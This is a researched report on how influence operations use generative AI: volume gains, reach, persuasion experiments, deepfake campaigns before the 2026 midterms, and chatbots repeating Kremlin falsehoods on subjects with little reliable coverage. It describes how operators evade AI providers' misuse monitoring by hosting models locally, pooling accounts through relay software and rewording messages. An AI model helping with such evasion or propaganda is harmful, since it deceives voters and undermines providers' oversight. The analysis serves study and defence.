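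Downloadable models are even harder to monitor, because an operator can run one on a private computer without sending prompts to any company. When Google found few Russian hackers on Gemini in 2024, it suggested they might be avoiding Western services to escape monitoring, and might be using Russian products, locally hosted models or a different Western assistant. Google was speculating about hackers, but propagandists have the same reasons for secrecy. The operators who remain visible on Gemini may be disproportionately careless, or doing work they don't consider sensitive.

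Google's countermeasures could strengthen this bias. The company disables the accounts it catches and uses what it learns to train Gemini to refuse similar requests. Propagandists who lose their accounts may well switch to other AI tools, so a future fall in Gemini misuse would not necessarily mean they were using less AI. Some attackers also hide among other users. In May 2026 Google described Chinese hacking groups that used relay software to pool accounts on Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's services, and influence operations could do the same.

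Even when Google has an operator's prompt, it may be unable to find the resulting post. Suppose an operator asks Gemini to polish a paragraph about immigration, changes a few sentences and publishes it on Telegram under an invented name. Google could search for Gemini's exact wording, but the edits might prevent a match, and translating the text or printing it as a leaflet almost certainly would. Tracing a post back to a model is no easier, because fluent English doesn't reveal which model produced it, or whether a model did. Investigators are sometimes lucky enough to find direct evidence. On websites run by CopyCop, a pro-Russian operation, some stories came with metadata showing that someone had instructed a language model to rewrite genuine news articles with a particular political slant.

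Google also has a commercial interest in how the threat is presented. It sells AI models, so it benefits if people believe that propagandists get little out of them, and it sells security products, so it also benefits if people believe that attackers are becoming more dangerous. The May report's cautious sections fit the first interest and its dramatic summary fits the second, though that doesn't make either of them wrong. Outsiders can't check because Google has not released the prompts or said how many there were. The three-quarters finding would be much less informative if it came from a few hundred prompts than if it came from a million.

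## What outside evidence says about AI and the reach of propaganda

Graphika's analysts have reached much the same conclusion as Google about AI propaganda using only what anyone can see online, without access to Gemini prompts or the accounts behind YouTube views. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), in *Cheap Tricks*, reviewed nine influence campaigns that had used AI. They found that AI let the operators work faster and on a larger scale, but the output was mostly poor and few real people engaged with it.

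Four of the campaigns were Russian or pro-Russian and four were Chinese or pro-Chinese, including DRAGONBRIDGE, which Graphika calls Spamouflage. The ninth used fake celebrity voices to promote India. The gain in volume is clear. CopyCop's operators, who rewrite news articles with AI, set up more than 200 websites in 2025. Another network, Falsos Amigos, used 11 websites and 16 social media accounts to recycle articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN in several languages while hiding their source.

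CopyCop's operators sometimes published their instructions to the model along with the article, and some images on the Falsos Amigos sites still had CGTN's logo. Anyone who looked at the page before publishing would have caught these mistakes, so they were probably due more to careless operators than to the limits of the software. A more careful propagandist could have done better with the same tools, and the tools have improved since.

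The study's evidence on reach comes from public engagement figures, which are harder to interpret than Google's internal data. One of the nine campaigns was Shadow Play, the network of AI-narrated YouTube channels that ASPI had found to have almost 120 million views. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy concluded that it had failed to win organic engagement, because some videos had no comments and the comments on others probably came from fake accounts. If they are right, the network is weaker evidence of an audience for AI narration than its view count suggests. But many people watch videos without commenting, so some of those views may have been real.

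Also, researchers had already exposed all nine campaigns, so the study could miss careful operators for the same reason Google could. The study includes one partial exception, CopyCop. VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, reported that CopyCop had achieved very high visibility, even though its posts got minimal engagement. Both can be true if people repeat a false story without interacting with the original post.

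### The GoLaxy documents and interviews in Taiwan and India

Leaked documents describe more ambitious uses of AI. In them, the Chinese company GoLaxy claims to have built AI into systems that collect data, profile individual users and write messages tailored to them as part of large influence operations. A system that did all this reliably would come close to the breakthrough Google has been watching for. Pamir Consulting, an outside firm, alleges that GoLaxy has links to the Chinese military.

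As of November 2025, however, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence of a campaign like the one in the documents. A company's account of its own product may be partly a sales pitch. But outside researchers would find tailored messages from believable accounts the hardest kind of propaganda to spot. The documents are therefore evidence that someone wants to use AI to produce more and better propaganda, but not that anyone has reached or persuaded people this way.

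Interviews give a better idea of everyday use. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India for a total of 64 hours. They spoke to 35 people in Taiwan, including fact-checkers, journalists and officials, between December 2023 and January 2024, during the "secret history" campaign against Tsai. The 37 people they interviewed in India, in June 2024 just after the national election, also included influencers, advertisers and political consultants who made content themselves.

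Many of the fact-checkers and journalists had expected a wave of deceptive deepfakes but saw relatively few. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious, partly to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. In Taiwan, interviewees saw deception as only one part of a larger effort to make certain views look more common than they were.

According to Daepp and colleagues, AI helped most with working across languages and formats and with avoiding detection. In one technique, which researchers call "AIPasta", AI rewords a message many times so that the copies appear to come from different people.

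This mostly supports Google's view that the gains are in productivity. But if rewording keeps accounts online for longer, the productivity gain could also increase reach. The interviews can't show whether this happened, because they record what people noticed, and in Taiwan the researchers interviewed people countering propaganda rather than those making it.

### DRAGONBRIDGE before the 2026 midterms

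DRAGONBRIDGE, also known as Spamouflage, was still trying to pass as American in the autumn of 2026. *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story of 30 October, describes accounts Graphika found questioning the integrity of the midterm elections and the legitimacy of American democracy. Their tactics closely resembled those Graphika had documented before the 2024 presidential election. Four accounts with a history of Spamouflage activity were amplifying personas styled as Donald Trump supporters.

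One account with more than 200,000 followers presented itself as a blog about Philippine culture but had begun posting pro-China material and divisive posts about the United States. Graphika could not tell whether the operators had hijacked the account, or whether its owner had sold it or lost control of it some other way. An operation with no subscribers can gain an audience by taking over an established account, but people who followed a blog about Philippine culture may not care much about American politics.

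Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University and has tracked the network, saw "no chance" that it would sway any real political conversation. He called it "famously bad at mimicking real Americans". His assessment agrees with Google's on reach and persuasion, but the report doesn't mention AI, so it can't show whether AI made any difference.

Linvill thought the network had been more effective at suppressing information. Its accounts often attack and harass members of the Chinese diaspora, as part of a wider effort by Beijing to silence views it dislikes. View counts measure almost none of this, and the same would be true of the abuse aimed at Lin Ching-yi before Taiwan's election. AI could plausibly make harassment worse just by reducing the effort it takes, since abusive messages don't have to be well written or convincing to frighten someone.

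### Experiments on persuasion

The experiments are harder to reconcile with Google's conclusion. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) ran a survey experiment with American respondents. They compared articles by foreign propagandists with articles written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and measured how many people agreed with the propagandists' main claims.

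| What respondents read | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| No article | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's article | 43.5% |

GPT-3's articles therefore had most of the effect of the original propaganda. When a person edited the instructions or picked the best articles, the results were more persuasive, and under certain conditions they matched the originals. This result is now mainly historical because current models are far more capable, but it showed early on that bad writing need not limit AI propaganda.

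Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda* (not the interview study of the same name), examined a real campaign that used DC Weekly, a website linked to Russia that posed as an American news outlet and had invented journalists. Until September 2023, its operators mostly copied articles from other sites word for word, often replacing the original outlet's name with their own. From 20 September, they had GPT-3 rewrite articles with a political slant. They also used AI to score possible articles for importance, and accidentally published some of the scores and instructions on the site.

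The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After switching to AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before the switch, and covered a wider range of topics. The operators had cut back for two months just before the switch, so comparing against those months would have exaggerated the increase. The researchers couldn't rule out that something else had changed at the same time.

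They also ran a survey experiment comparing articles from before and after the switch, and found that the newer ones were no less persuasive. This is good evidence that AI can raise volume without making each article less effective, though not that it made the articles more persuasive. The finding complicates Graphika's description of the output as cheap but shoddy.

Neither experiment measures reach, because survey participants see whatever the researchers show them. An article that persuades one in five readers would persuade 200 people if researchers gave it to 1,000, but only one if operators posted it on a channel with five real viewers. Making the article twice as persuasive would add one more person on that channel, while getting the original to 5,000 viewers would persuade 1,000.

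### How Russian stories found an audience

Propagandists could reach people long before they had generative AI. The 2025 paper *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that Russia's Internet Research Agency employed 400 people to produce its content, and published almost 1,000 items a week at the height of its work on the 2016 American election. AI might replace many of those 400 people, but the agency's material reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users without it. Researchers still disagree about what effect the material had.

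A more recent Russian campaign, Storm-1516, also found an audience. Linvill and his colleague Patrick Warren describe their study of 11 false stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). The campaign's operators invent a story, publish it and then use social media influencers to bring it to communities inclined to believe it. If this works, ordinary people start repeating the story without knowing where it came from.

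The stories accused Zelenskyy of corruption and extravagance, and often included a word that people hadn't previously associated with him. One claimed his wife had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery. The researchers could therefore count the posts on X that mentioned both Zelenskyy and "Cartier" before and after the story appeared. On average, a new story accounted for about 8% of all discussion of Zelenskyy on X in the following week.

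This is much stronger evidence of reach than a view count, although it measures attention rather than belief. Someone who wrote a post mocking the Cartier story would presumably count towards the 8%. Linvill doesn't see that as a failure for the operators, because he thinks they want to change what people talk about more than what they think. Politicians may then mistake the conversation for public opinion.

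The result shows that covert propaganda can find an audience. It doesn't contradict Google's narrower claim about AI, since the researchers attribute the spread to influencers and receptive communities. AI may have helped indirectly. DC Weekly carried a false story about Zelenskyy buying yachts, which tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated on social media. Wack and colleagues think the site's constant supply of recycled articles, which AI later helped to write, served mainly to make it look like a genuine news outlet. It is unclear how much that helped the yacht story. Linvill and Warren also co-wrote Wack's study, so a good deal of the outside evidence on Russian campaigns comes from one research group.

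### Operation Overload and inflated views

Operation Overload, also known as Matryoshka, relies much more visibly on AI. Google singled it out in May 2026 for apparently cloning journalists' voices. Its operators impersonate news outlets, officials, researchers and fact-checkers, and before the 2024 Paris Olympics they promoted an AI-generated film with a fake Tom Cruise. Graphika found that the campaign largely failed to reach people outside its own network.

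Before the 2026 midterms, the operators impersonated celebrities again. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) reports that Antibot4Navalny, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, gave 16 of the videos to a Russian investigative outlet. In them, fake celebrities appeared under the CNN logo, called Democrats criminals and told people not to vote for them. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg investigation that named Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher among those impersonated.

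Bloomberg found that bots were inflating the videos' view counts. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) summarises the findings: a clip could get up to 200,000 views in its first hour and then no more. The posts had almost no likes or reposts. If real people had been watching, the views would probably have tailed off gradually and at least a few viewers would have reacted. AI gave the operators famous faces and voices, which arguably improved the quality of the videos, but there is little sign that it brought them an audience.

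Another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, showed how little volume alone can achieve. Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) estimates that more than 1,000 fake accounts quoted its posts at least 150,000 times over three days in October, in replies to politicians, news outlets and sports accounts. The original posts drew little authentic engagement. However, Google had indexed the fake news articles behind the campaign, and Alethea warned that AI chatbots might cite them when answering questions about the election.

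### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared on X in which a supposed former student falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of sexual assault. Linvill linked it to Storm-1516, partly because accounts that shared it had also shared earlier Storm-1516 material, according to *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press story published by MPR News. Hany Farid, a deepfake researcher at Dartmouth College, judged that AI had probably generated the video.

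Jessica Brandt, a former head of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that the video had more than 850,000 views in its first day. Meduza cites an NBC News report that a single post had more than 1.3 million. Bots may account for some of these views, but copies with hundreds of shares were still online a week later, after X had removed the original posts. The video probably reached far more people than anything DRAGONBRIDGE made with AI presenters. AI supplied the speaker, but Storm-1516 already had accounts to spread the video and had made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president, in 2024.

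The next morning, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overview (the summary above its search results) and Microsoft's Copilot about the false claim. All three repeated it, and AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the accusation. People who asked these tools about Talarico could therefore get the Russian story without seeing the video, and it would look like an answer rather than a stranger's post.

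Brandt attributes the problem to a "data void", a period when propagandists have written about a subject but reliable sources haven't yet. She thinks Storm-1516 may have benefited without trying to influence the chatbots. Google's reports on Gemini misuse cover people who use it to make propaganda, so they would not capture this kind of reach.

Other tests suggest that the weakness is greatest on new or obscure subjects. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test NPR and NewsGuard ran that August, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. The stories had presumably been around long enough for someone to rebut them.

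GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports tests on subjects deliberately chosen for their lack of mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%. These rates don't apply to ordinary questions about well-covered news.

NewsGuard asked the chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Its test shows how they answered, but not how many people asked the same question. A voter would probably ask it only after hearing the rumour, so in this case the chatbots may have done more to confirm the rumour for people who were unsure about it than to spread it to people who hadn't heard it.
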